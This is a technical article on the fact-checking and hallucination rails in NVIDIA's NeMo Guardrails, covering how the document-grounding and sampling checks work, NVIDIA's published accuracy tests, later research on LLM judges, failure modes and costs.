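# Fact-checking and hallucination rails in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

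## NeMo Guardrails and the place of factual checks in it

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA for putting programmable checks, called guardrails or rails, around a large language model. A rail can stop a customer-service bot from discussing politics, or block an abusive message before it reaches the model. Some rails check for factual errors, which they can do by comparing an answer with documents, comparing it with other answers from the same model, or passing it to an outside checker.

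NVIDIA announced the NeMo Guardrails toolkit on 25 April 2023. That day in Fortune, *Executives know the generative A.I. boom is a big deal* (Kahn, 2023) covered it as a product meant to help nervous companies start using generative AI. NVIDIA's own announcement, *Right on Track* (Cohen), described topical guardrails that keep a bot on its subject, security guardrails that limit its connections to outside software, and safety guardrails that cover accuracy and the filtering of unwanted language.

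*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu et al., 2023), published in October, gives the fullest account of the system's design and reports results from its first tests. It appeared in the demonstrations track of EMNLP 2023, a large conference on language processing. Traian Rebedea and Razvan Dinu, listed as equal contributors, wrote it with their NVIDIA colleagues Makesh Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Jonathan Cohen. Cohen also wrote the announcement.

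The design is best treated as the team's, because little else about Dinu's own part is on record. NVIDIA's *Releases*, the project's list of versions, credits an account named drazvan with evaluation tooling, exception support and the guardrails library for Colang 2.0. The handle looks like Dinu's name with the order reversed, but the list doesn't confirm who owns it. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational-linguistics papers, lists only the paper by Rebedea and colleagues under Dinu's name, and Dinu does not seem to have discussed the factual rails in a public talk or interview.

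### The runtime and Colang

The toolkit works as a proxy between the user and the language model. A user's message goes first to the Guardrails runtime, which decides what to send to the model, and the model's reply passes back through the runtime before the user sees it. Rebedea and colleagues contrast this with embedded rails, which a developer trains into the model itself, for instance by rewarding replies that people rate highly. Embedded rails are hard to change while the application is running. A programmable rail is stored in a file that the application's developer can read and edit, and it works with whatever model is behind the proxy.

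Developers write these rules in Colang, a language NVIDIA made for describing conversations, with a syntax between English and Python. It relies on canonical forms, which are short paraphrases of what a message means. In an example from NVIDIA's technical launch post, "Hi" and "Hey there!" both have the canonical form *express greeting*. A flow is a sequence of steps built from these forms, such as the user expressing a greeting, the bot greeting back, and the bot asking how the user is. Flows can branch and call Python code.

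Older dialogue systems could recognize only the user intents that someone had written out in advance. In NeMo Guardrails, the language model generates the canonical form, guided by the developer's examples, so a message that matches none of the examples still gets a usable label. If no flow fits that label, the model also generates the next step. A travel bot with a flow for booking bus tickets should be able to generate a similar one for flights.

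The paper sorts rails into two families. Topical rails steer the conversation through flows. Execution rails call a Python function that inspects the model's input or output. They include the factual checks and the checks for harmful content. NVIDIA's current documentation, *Guardrails Configuration*, instead groups rails by when they run: on the user's input, on the dialogue, on retrieved text, around a call to a tool or custom action, or on the model's output. "Execution rail" now covers only the checks around tools and actions. The factual checks are output rails because they run on an answer after the model has generated it.

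### One question, from message to answer

One of the paper's sample bots answers questions about the US monthly employment report, such as how many people were unemployed in March.

Input rails, if the developer has set any, run first and can reject or alter the message. The runtime then searches a database of example messages for the five most similar to the question and puts them into a prompt along with their canonical forms. The model completes the pattern with a canonical form for the new question, such as *ask about household survey data*. The temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies between samples, is zero for this call. If the canonical form matches a flow, that flow supplies the next step. Otherwise a second model call, also at temperature zero, generates it.

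The next step here is to answer from the report, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The bot searches its document collection for passages that seem relevant to the question. The toolkit stores these passages as "relevant chunks" so that later rails can read them. A developer with a separate search system can also supply the chunks along with the question. Retrieval rails can then drop a chunk or mask private details in it. Finally, another model call, with the chunks in its prompt and a temperature of 0.7 or 1, produces the answer.

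Output rails run before the user sees the answer. If the flow has turned on fact-checking for this type of question, a further prompt asks a model whether the chunks support the answer. If the result is no, the paper's sample flow deletes the answer and the bot tells the user that it does not know. Because fact-checking is turned on within the flow, a developer can check every answer about the report and skip the check for small talk. In the project's README, NVIDIA presents this control as an advantage of modelling the dialogue as well as filtering text.

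### Grounded answers and true answers

The document check tests whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the supplied evidence supports it. It does not test directly for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. Rebedea and colleagues frame the test as one of entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "In March 5.8 million people were unemployed" entails "more than five million people were unemployed in March", but it does not entail "unemployment fell in March", even though that might also be true.

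Suppose the correct figure is 5.8 million, but the copy of the report in the bot's collection misprints it as 8.5 million. A check that worked perfectly would pass an answer of 8.5 million because it is grounded in the report, even though it is false. It would also block the correct answer if the model gave it from its training data, because that answer would be ungrounded. Misprints are rare, but out-of-date documents have the same effect, and most organisations have many of them.

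NVIDIA blurs this distinction in its instructions. *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* gives a sample prompt for checking whether the answer is "grounded and entailed", but explains a "yes" as meaning that the answer is factually correct. Rebedea and colleagues were more careful in 2023, treating a failed check as a sign that the answer may be incorrect.

### The threefold cost, and which rails got faster

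Rebedea and colleagues estimate that using the toolkit costs about three times as much as a normal model call and takes about three times as long. The increase comes from the dialogue machinery, which makes one call for the canonical form, one for the next step and one for the reply. Each call needs the previous call's result, so the runtime cannot batch them. The longer prompts also add a little expense and delay. A factual rail adds more of both, and it cannot start until there is an answer to check.

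NVIDIA has since reduced the number of model calls needed for dialogue. *NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0* added a mode that does all three steps in a single call, and another that matches messages to examples by numerical similarity. The single call seems to lose little accuracy. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports that, on a set of banking questions, it labelled the user's message with 75% accuracy using OpenAI's text-davinci-003, against 77% for the ordinary method. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the figures were 81% for the single call and 73% for the ordinary method. Three calls remain the default, and neither mode reduces the computation needed for a factual check.

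Later releases sped up the rails, but mostly not the factual ones. The exception is an option, added in version 0.15, that runs several input or output rails in parallel. It works with any type of flow, so a fact check can run at the same time as a moderation check on the same answer. The user then waits only as long as the slower check takes, but the number of model calls stays the same.

Version 0.18 added a cache that stores a checking model's response and reuses it when the same prompt comes up again. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version recommend it for safety models, where identical inputs are common. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* documents support only for the company's content-safety, topic-control and jailbreak-detection models. (A jailbreak is a message crafted to get round a model's restrictions.) Extending the cache to the document check would probably achieve little, because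 prompts must match exactly apart from spacing, and a fact-checking prompt contains retrieved passages and a freshly generated answer, which will seldom repeat word for word.

The larger change was IORails, a second engine that calls rails directly, without executing Colang flows, and can run them in parallel. NVIDIA introduced it as an opt-in feature in version 0.21, according to its *Release Notes*. In that version, the engine could run only content-safety, topic-safety and jailbreak checks, according to NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*. The *Release Notes* state that by version 0.24 it could run every built-in rail that does not depend on context from Colang.

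That condition excludes most of the factual rails. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 output checks, of which IORails can run 29. Six of the other seven need the retrieved chunks, which the engine does not supply. These six include the toolkit's own document check and the rails for AlignScore and Lynx, two outside models that score answers against evidence. IORails cannot run the seventh, which compares an answer with further samples, because it needs the prompt that produced the answer. Two commercial services run on the new engine, Cleanlab's trustworthiness check and AutoAlign's fact check.

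NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* explains that, by default, the older engine runs the whole configuration if it contains any rail that IORails cannot run. Adding the document check to a bot whose safety rails run on IORails therefore moves those rails off the faster engine too. A bot that uses the toolkit's built-in document search cannot use IORails even without the check.

The current version, 0.25.0, came out on 19 November 2026, according to the *nemoguardrails* page on pepy.tech, a download tracker. The page lists about 479,000 downloads in the latest 30 days, including those by automated build systems.

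### The published tests and the authors' warning

NVIDIA has published measurements of the factual rails in the paper and on the evaluation page of the documentation. It dates its test of the sampling check to June 2023 and its test of the document check to November 2023, with results for Google's gemini-1.0-pro added to both in March 2024. The other general-purpose models tested are OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

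Rebedea and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA regularly updated its evaluation page with results for new models. The page now explains how to switch back to LangChain, an outside software framework, but still shows the old factual results. Gitpedia, a mirror of the project's changelog, lists the option to switch back under version 0.22, from May 2026.

All the accuracy figures in these tests therefore come from models several generations older than the ones a developer would use today. A newer model would probably follow the checking prompt more reliably. But in most set-ups it would also generate the answers, and its errors may be harder to catch, so checking accuracy could still be lower than the old scores.

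"NeMo Guardrails: A Toolkit for Controllable and Safe LLM Applications with Programmable Rails" advises developers to avoid using the toolkit as a stand-alone solution where possible, especially for safety, and to combine programmable rails with the safeguards already trained into the model. The paper's evidence for combining them comes from tests on harmful requests, not factual accuracy. On its own, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of harmful requests. Adding rails on both input and output raised this to close to 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. The paper presents its sample applications, including the one for fact-checking and hallucination, as demonstrations of how to build rails, not as ready-made safety features, and asks developers to test their rails thoroughly before putting an application into production. NVIDIA also warns in the current README that the built-in rails "may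 or may not be suitable" for a given production use.

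## Checking an answer against retrieved documents

NVIDIA's self-check fact-checking rail prompts a general language model, usually the one that wrote the answer, to judge whether the retrieved passages support that answer. It needs only a prompt and a few lines of configuration, with no additional model or outside service.

### From the switch to the verdict

To set up the rail, a developer adds the flow `self check facts` to the list of output rails and puts a prompt for it in a separate file. If the prompt is missing, the toolkit reports an error on loading. The rail still does nothing until a flow sets the variable `$check_facts` to true. In the employment-report bot, the flow for questions about the report would set it just before the bot answers.

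After the model generates an answer, the runtime sets `$check_facts` back to false, so the setting applies to only one answer. The runtime puts the relevant chunks into the prompt as the "evidence" and the answer as the "hypothesis", and the checking model replies yes or no. The toolkit converts a yes to a score of 1.0 and a no to 0.0, and blocks the answer if the score is below 0.5. The user sees a standard refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", unless the developer has written another. In the paper's sample flow, the user was told that the bot did not know. The newer standard refusal could make users think they had asked about a forbidden subject.

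NVIDIA explains that the rail returns a number for consistency with methods such as AlignScore, which give graded scores. The self-check's number conveys only a yes or no. Mintlify's *Retrieval Rails*, a third-party guide to the toolkit, reproduces an older version of the code in which the only possible scores are 0 and 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.8 would therefore change nothing. One example configuration in the guide blocks answers that score below 0.4 and attaches a warning to those between 0.4 and 0.6, but the self-check would never trigger that warning.

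NVIDIA leaves the check off by default so that a bot can skip it for small talk. Skipping it saves a model call and avoids blocking harmless replies such as "You're welcome!", which does not follow from a report on unemployment.

The bot skips this check if the model gives a question about the report the wrong canonical form, because the flow that sets `$check_facts` then never runs. In NVIDIA's test on banking questions, OpenAI's models mislabelled about a quarter of messages under the ordinary method, although that test had 77 topics and most bots have fewer. A developer can avoid the problem with a flow that matches any user message, but the bot then has to check every answer.

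### What the prompt asks

The sample prompt tells the model to determine whether the hypothesis is "grounded and entailed" by the evidence, to use only the evidence, and to answer yes or no. The restriction to the evidence is meant to stop the model from approving a statement that matches its training data but isn't supported by the documents.

The prompt has slots for the evidence and the answer, but not for the user's question. If the bot replies only "5.8 million", the checking model has to infer what the number counts. The rail also cannot be relied on to detect that a grounded answer is irrelevant. If the user asks about March and the bot correctly reports the figure for February, the answer will probably pass because the evidence supports it.

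In *LLM Self-Check*, NVIDIA describes the sample prompts as only a starting point and warns that the rail depends heavily on how well the model follows its prompt.

### When there is no verdict

When the check itself has not worked, this rail has either blocked the answer (failed closed) or let it through (failed open), depending on what went wrong.

If there are no relevant chunks, the rail has nothing to compare the answer with, and in the code that Mintlify reproduces, it passes the answer without calling a model. But a bot that answers without retrieved passages relies on what the model learned in training, which is when invented facts are most likely. NVIDIA's page on the rail does not mention this case. A developer can add a step that stops the bot from answering when the search returns nothing, as one of Mintlify's sample flows does.

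The rail blocks an answer if the checking model runs out of tokens (words or word fragments) before giving a verdict. The older code limited each call to three generated tokens, enough for "yes" or "no". Reasoning models also generate tokens while they work through a problem, and these count towards the limit, so a reasoning model could reach it and return nothing. Version 0.22 included a fix to "unblock reasoning models" in the self-checks, and the default limit is now 1,024 tokens.

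A long chain of reasoning can still exceed that limit. When it does, the rail logs a warning and returns 0.0, which blocks the answer. NVIDIA added this rule because the scoring code would otherwise treat an empty reply as a pass. Blocking is the safer failure, but the user sees the same refusal as for an ungrounded answer, and the difference appears only in the log. Models tend to reason longer about harder cases, so the answers blocked this way will probably be the complicated ones. NVIDIA's remedy is to set a higher limit for the checking prompt.

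### NVIDIA's tests on MS MARCO

Rebedea and colleagues tested the rail on MS MARCO, a public dataset of questions, answers and supporting passages. To create ungrounded answers, they had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers to look similar but lack support in the passage. They used equal numbers of grounded and ungrounded answers, so guessing would score 50%. Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored about 80% as checkers.

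For its November 2023 test, NVIDIA sampled 100 correct answers and made an incorrect version of each. It reported positive entailment accuracy, the share of grounded answers that the checker passes, and negative entailment accuracy, the share of ungrounded answers that it rejects. AlignScore, tested the same way, scored between the OpenAI models and Gemini overall.

| Checking model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Overall | Average time per check |
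|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 92% | 69% | 80.5% | 188.8 ms |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 76% | 89% | 82.5% | 435.1 ms |
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 93% | 81.5% | 272.2 ms |
| gemini-1.0-pro (added March 2024) | 92% | 93% | 92.5% | 704.5 ms |

The three OpenAI models are within two points of one another overall, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lets through almost a third of the ungrounded answers, while text-davinci-003 blocks almost a third of the grounded ones. Gemini does well on both measures but takes nearly four times as long as the fastest model.

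Rebedea and colleagues wrote that gpt-3.5-turbo was better at catching ungrounded answers and text-davinci-003 better at passing grounded ones, but the table shows the reverse. The gaps are only four and six answers in 100, which could easily be chance, so neither ranking is very reliable. Even for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which scored 69%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 77%.

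### What the percentages mean for 1,000 answers

Half of the answers in the test were ungrounded, which would be an alarming rate for a real bot. Suppose instead that a bot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are ungrounded. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the checker, the rail would block 69 of the ungrounded answers and 72 of the 900 grounded ones. With gemini-1.0-pro, it would block 93 ungrounded answers and again 72 grounded ones. With text-davinci-003, it would also block 93 ungrounded answers, but it would block 270 grounded ones.

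The rail reduces the share of ungrounded answers shown to users from 10% to 3.6% with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and to 0.8% with Gemini. But about half of the answers it blocks are grounded (72 of 141 with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and 72 of 165 with Gemini).

This proportion gets worse when fewer of the bot's answers are ungrounded. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are ungrounded, a checker with Gemini's accuracy blocks 79 good answers to catch nine bad ones. A developer whose bot rarely gives ungrounded answers might reasonably decide that the rail does more harm than good, or show a warning instead of a refusal.

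### Synthetic errors and real ones

text-davinci-003 wrote ungrounded answers for the paper's test and was then one of the models that had to spot them. This could have biased its score in either direction. It might have found its own rewrites easy to recognise, or it might have missed errors that it had found plausible enough to write. NVIDIA's evaluation tool works in a similar way. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_factcheck* describes a language model that "acts as an adversary" and alters each answer to make it incorrect. Neither description includes a person confirming that the altered answers really are ungrounded.

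A larger problem is that deliberately altered answers may not resemble the errors models make when prompted to answer accurately. Datasets in which people have marked the unsupported statements in ordinary model output provide better evidence about those errors.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested several newer models on such data. One of their datasets, FaithBench, contains summaries of 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. It is harder than everyday material because its creators chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed. Tamber, Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the positive and negative accuracies, which is comparable to NVIDIA's overall figure. With an ordinary prompt and no examples, GPT-4o scored 65.9% on FaithBench and OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning,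 scored 68.8%. On question-answering data from RAGTruth, another human-labelled collection, o3-mini scored 81.6%.

The errors in such data can be very small. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, a news report called a chemical "reportedly carcinogenic", and a summary by the model Grok-3 left out "reportedly".

The study's own method, FaithJudge, adds other summaries of the same article to the judging model's prompt, along with the errors that people found in them. This raised o3-mini's score to 84.0% on FaithBench and 85.4% on the RAGTruth questions. The method suits a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same articles. A live bot gets new questions that have no annotated answers, so the ordinary prompt's scores are a better guide to how well the NeMo rail can perform. Labelled examples from the bot's own subject might still help, but the study did not test that.

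FaithJudge also often missed statements that were true but absent from the article. Tamber and colleagues report that it passed 50 of 84 summaries whose only fault was including such statements. The human annotators often disagreed about these cases too, but the result suggests that telling a model to ignore its own knowledge may not be enough, at least when the added statement is correct.

The NeMo rail usually has a model check its own answers, so it matters whether models favor themselves. When Tamber and colleagues had three models judge themselves and one another, none ranked itself higher than the other two ranked it. But the models differed greatly in strictness. Out of 511 answers by o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29, o3-mini itself flagged 64 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. Changing the checking model can therefore triple the number of refusals, even if the bot's answers stay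 the same.

Results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists with newer models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 2,675 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth. It reached a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, missing 5.9% of the answers with unsupported content and wrongly flagging 28.8% of the others. In the 1,000-answer example, it would catch 94 of the 100 bad answers and block 259 of the 900 good ones.

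Some of those false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. The prompt was also more detailed than NVIDIA's and included the original instruction, so the NeMo rail might behave differently with the same model. But there is no reason in these figures to expect that switching to a recent model would be enough to fix the rail.

Asking the model to score how sure it is would not help much either, because it would still give most of its mistakes high scores. Liu and colleagues found that, across five kinds of error, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts and in 69% of its wrong ones.

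*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a smaller test of a working application, a policy assistant for students. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its answers for groundedness from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost the same, 1.67 for the model and 1.63 for the people, but their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Matching averages are good enough for comparing two versions of a bot, but a rail has to judge each answer correctly.

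### One verdict for the whole answer

MS MARCO answers are mostly short, often a single fact. A real bot may reply with a paragraph of ten claims, nine of them grounded in the retrieved documents. The rail gives one verdict for the whole paragraph, so it either lets the ungrounded claim through or blocks the nine grounded ones too.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are isolated or subtle. In the test by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol caught 91% of the answers in which annotators had marked one unsupported passage, and 99% of those with two or more. It caught 95% of the answers with an obvious error, but 78% of those with only subtle errors.

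An alternative is to split the answer into separate claims and check each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares this with a single overall judgement, using the same models and inputs. When the bad answers contradicted the reference text, checking by claim was at least as accurate as the single judgement with all four models tested. The largest gain was about three points, from 93% to 96%, with slightly fewer tokens. When the bad answers were merely incomplete, checking by claim was less accurate, by 7 to 16 points on one dataset, because a list of the answer's claims does not show what is missing. This matters little for the NeMo rail, since an incomplete answer can still be fully grounded.

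However, Tamber and colleagues found no benefit from splitting with the strongest models they tested. GPT-4o averaged 73% over four datasets when it checked separate claims and about 77% when it judged whole summaries. The prompts differed and another model did the splitting, so the gap may not be due to splitting alone. Splitting would still let a developer remove the faulty sentence and keep the rest, which the current rail cannot do.

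### Dependence on retrieval

In the MS MARCO test, the checker receives a passage known to support the correct answer, but a live rail has only what the bot's search found. If the search misses the right page of the employment report or returns last year's report, even a perfect checker can block a true answer or pass a false one. NVIDIA's accuracy figures exclude these search failures, so they measure only the checking step and probably overstate how well the whole system works.

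The checker also uses the same chunks that the model used to write the answer, so it has no independent way to detect that retrieval returned the wrong ones.

### The cost of a check

Each check requires one extra model call, with a prompt that contains the answer and all the retrieved evidence. The developer therefore pays to process the evidence twice, once to write the answer and once to check it. Retrieving more passages may help find the right one, but it also makes every check more expensive. The checking model's reply is normally one word and costs almost nothing, though a reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens first.

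In tests by Liu and colleagues on the RAGTruth answers, gpt-6-sol took about two seconds per check and cost roughly $4 per 1,000 checks. They also tested decision models, which choose between fixed labels instead of writing text. Perplexity's decision model had the same balanced accuracy as gpt-6-sol, but took a third of a second per check and cost about three cents per 1,000. It wrongly flagged fewer good answers than gpt-6-sol (3.2%) but missed more bad ones (31.5%). That may be better for a bot that is usually right, though a developer would probably have to write a custom action to use such a model in NeMo Guardrails.

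## Checking an answer against further samples from the same model

NeMo Guardrails has the self-check hallucination rail for questions that a bot must answer without documents. The rail sends the prompt to the same model again, collects two more answers and compares them with the first. If they conflict with the first answer, the rail treats it as a probable hallucination.

NVIDIA took the idea from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which explains it with two unfinished sentences. A model whose training text often mentioned Messi gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". It may spread the probability over many occupations after "John Smith is a", and whichever one it picks is likely to be wrong. Companies that sell access to a model often hide these probabilities, but a developer can estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly. A fact the model has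 learned tends to appear in every sample, while an invented detail tends to change.

### From two more answers to a verdict

A developer sets up the rail the same way as the document check, using the flow `self check hallucination` and the variable `$check_hallucination`. NVIDIA's example turns the rail on for questions about people, where NVIDIA considers models more likely to make mistakes.

Once the model has answered, the toolkit requests two more answers at temperature 1, which is high enough for them to vary. It joins these into one passage, the "context", and treats the original answer as the "hypothesis". It then prompts a model at the lowest temperature to answer yes or no on whether the hypothesis agrees with the context. The number of extra answers is a constant in the code, and NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.hallucination.actions* lists no parameter for changing it.

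Since version 0.20, the toolkit has removed the temperature setting from calls to OpenAI's reasoning models, according to GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026). With those models, OpenAI's default determines how much the samples vary.

If the verdict is no, the rail replaces the answer with "I don't know the answer to that." A developer can set `$hallucination_warning` to show the original answer instead, followed by a note that it may not be accurate. The sample flow that Rebedea and colleagues published in 2023 only gave a warning.

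### What the rail leaves out of SelfCheckGPT

NVIDIA describes the rail as a "slight variation" of SelfCheckGPT, but the rail is much simpler. SelfCheckGPT has five versions, which compare the samples in different ways. The rail most resembles the one that prompts a language model to make the comparison.

| | SelfCheckGPT with prompts | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Extra answers | 20 | 2 |
| What the checker judges | Each sentence against each sample | The whole answer against both samples together |
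| Checking calls for an eight-sentence answer | 160 | 1 |
| Result | A score from 0 to 1 for each sentence | One yes or no |

For every sentence and every sample, SelfCheckGPT prompts a model to decide whether the sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. The score for sentence *i* is the average over the *N* samples:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

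A sentence therefore scores 0.75 if 15 of the 20 samples fail to support it, and a developer could choose the highest score to accept.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, that text-davinci-003 had written without sources. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Averaged over each passage, the SelfCheckGPT scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The best measure based on the model's own word probabilities reached 0.58.

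Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.76. This doesn't necessarily justify NVIDIA's choice of two, because with passages of about eight sentences, the four-sample score averages some 32 separate judgements, while the rail makes only one.

A check against two samples can be much less accurate than one against 20. Suppose a model repeats a date it knows in 90% of samples and a date it has invented in 50%, and the checker always recognises a difference. If the rail blocks an answer when either of two samples differs, it catches 75% of the invented dates but blocks 19% of the correct ones. If it blocks only when both differ, it blocks 1% of the correct dates but catches only 25% of the invented ones. With 20 samples, a rule that blocks when at least six differ would catch 98% of the invented dates and block about 1% of the correct ones.

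NVIDIA's prompt does not specify how to judge an answer when the two samples contradict each other, or what counts as "agreement," so both are left to the checking model. If the original answer mentions a prize that neither sample includes, the samples neither support nor contradict the claim. SelfCheckGPT's question, whether the sample supports the sentence, is less ambiguous.

The checker has to be fairly capable. Manakul and colleagues found that two weaker models, text-curie-001 and LLaMA, could not do the comparison effectively. A capable model can check its own answers, however. With four samples, text-davinci-003 reached a correlation of 0.73 when checking its own passages, compared with 0.76 when gpt-3.5-turbo checked them.

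Mintlify notes that NVIDIA's code contains a reminder to add a version based on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two sentences are. That version would avoid the checking call, but BERTScore's correlation in the SelfCheckGPT tests was only 0.58. A small model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction reached 0.74, so it would probably be a better replacement.

### Twenty questions with no right answer

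Rebedea and colleagues tested the rail on 20 false-premise questions, which have no correct answer because they assume something untrue. One was "When was the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico established?" The model passed if it said it could not answer or warned that it might be wrong. If it did neither, the rail could still flag the answer. The table also includes the results from NVIDIA's evaluation page.

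| Model | Intercepted by the model alone | Intercepted with the rail | Share of the model's failures caught by the rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (documentation) | 65% | 90% | 71% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (paper's main text) | 65% | 95% | 86% |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 60% | 80% | 50% |

The two results for gpt-3.5-turbo differ by one question. The paper's appendix gives the improvement as 25 points, which matches the documentation, so 90% is more likely to be right.

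The Gemini result probably comes from a different set of questions. NVIDIA reports that the model returned an error on 6.7% of them, which is impossible with 20 questions, since one error would be 5% and two would be 10%. All three Gemini percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 15 (9, 12 and 1), so the set probably had 15 questions or a multiple of 15. Comparing Gemini with the OpenAI models is therefore risky.

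The samples are also very small. With text-davinci-003, the rail caught 14 of 20 bad answers, for a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%. gpt-3.5-turbo gave only seven bad answers, and if the rail caught five of them, the interval is about 36% to 92%.

None of the 20 questions has a correct answer, so a rail that flagged everything would score 100%. The test therefore cannot measure how often the rail would block a good answer, which most developers would want to know before turning it on. A larger set of the same kind of questions would have the same limitation.

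False-premise questions may also be unusually easy for this method. The undersea city has no true founding date, and the training text is unlikely to have repeated a false one, so there is little to keep the model's answers consistent. That may not hold for the many real errors that are small mistakes about real things.

The SelfCheckGPT tests are closer to that situation. In one, Manakul and colleagues left out passages that were entirely made up and looked for seriously wrong sentences in the rest. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. The prompt version scored 53%, against 30% for random guessing, which still means many false alarms, even with 20 samples and a separate score for each sentence.

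A developer can get some idea of the false-alarm rate from NVIDIA's evaluation tool, *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_hallucination*. For each question, the tool generates two extra responses, as the rail does, and flags any inconsistency. It accepts any list of questions, so a developer can use only questions that the bot is known to answer correctly, in which case every flag is a false alarm.

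### Errors that repeat

If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the rail passes it. A model trained before a company changed its chief executive may name the previous one in all three answers. A misprint in a retrieved document would probably also appear in all three, because the extra answers use the same prompt as the original.

Samples from a second model can reveal some of these errors. In *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) compared the two approaches on the task of marking the false parts of answers written by various open models. They compared each word of an answer with the words in alternative answers, and marked any word that had no close enough match. They then measured how much the marked text overlapped with what human annotators had marked.

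Across ten languages, the average overlap was 40.9% when the alternative answers came from the model that had written the original, and 46.9% when they came from GPT-4o-mini. Marking every word as false would have scored 37.5%, so sampling from the same model added little. Wastl and colleagues got the best result, 51.7%, by prompting GPT-4o-mini to find the false parts without any alternative answers.

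GPT-4o-mini was also stronger than most of the models that generated the answers, so its advantage may come from its wider factual knowledge and not from being a different model. The core settings sampled at temperatures of only 0.1 to 0.3, which make a model more likely to give the same answer each time than NVIDIA's setting of 1 does. For answers by models with more than 8 billion parameters, sampling from the same model usually did better than prompting GPT-4o-mini, at least in the languages that Wastl and colleagues analysed by model size. The average may therefore understate how well the method would work with a large commercial model.

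The method also depended on a threshold tuned for each model. Wastl and colleagues had no tuning data for four languages, and in those the same-model approach scored 28.1%, barely above the 26.9% for marking everything. The NeMo rail has no threshold, so a developer can adjust its strictness only by rewriting the prompt or changing the model.

Documents, where available, are better evidence than more samples. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. NVIDIA allows the sampling check in bots that retrieve documents, but Mintlify recommends the document check for such bots, and the SelfCheckGPT result supports that advice.

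### Models that return one answer at a time

Some model services return only one answer per request. In the older code that Mintlify describes, the rail requests both extra answers in one call, using the parameter `n`. If the model does not support `n`, the rail logs a warning and reports that it found no hallucination. A developer who moved a bot from OpenAI to another provider could therefore lose the check without noticing.

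This behaviour came from a fix, included in NVIDIA's list of releases, to make the hallucination check work with models from companies other than OpenAI. The code had previously warned that the check worked only with OpenAI's models, and the fix added the test for `n`.

The code also reports no hallucination if it cannot find the prompt that produced the answer. This can happen when a bot's own retrieval code calls the model outside the toolkit, so the developer has to make sure the prompt is saved where the rail can find it.

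NVIDIA's current documentation is unclear on whether the rail still lets an answer through when the model cannot return several answers. The old test examined a LangChain object, but it has probably changed, because version 0.22 made LangChain optional and introduced a new model interface. According to NVIDIA's reference page, the function returns a blocking outcome if it detects a hallucination and "otherwise an allowing outcome". Taken literally, this means the rail would allow an answer it could not check.

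NVIDIA's release notes for version 0.24 state that output rails now fail closed if an action fails while an answer is streaming. This does not help the sampling check, because the change applies only to IORails, the engine that cannot run that check.

A developer using another company's model should therefore test the rail before relying on it, for example by asking about several people who do not exist. If the bot invents a different biography each time and the rail never flags one, the check is probably not running. The limitation is avoidable in principle, because two separate requests would produce the same kind of samples as a single request for two answers.

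### The cost of two more answers

Unlike the document check, which adds only one short call, the sampling check needs two more full answers as well as a checking call.

For a bot with a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, the two extra answers add 400 tokens of output and the verdict adds about one, so output roughly triples, from 200 tokens to 601. The model also processes the original prompt again, along with a checking prompt that contains all three answers and about 50 tokens of instructions. Input rises from 1,000 tokens to about 2,650 if the service processes the original prompt once for both extra answers, or 3,650 if it does so separately for each.

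Providers usually charge more for generated tokens than for input. If a generated token costs five times as much, the whole exchange costs about 2.8 times as much as the answer alone in the first case and 3.3 times as much in the second. Reasoning models raise the cost further because they also reason before each of the two extra answers.

The user also waits longer, because an output rail starts only after the first answer is complete. In theory the model could generate all three answers at once, since the extra two depend only on the original prompt. As it is, the wait roughly doubles if the service generates the two extra answers in parallel and roughly triples if it generates them one after the other, plus the time for the checking call.

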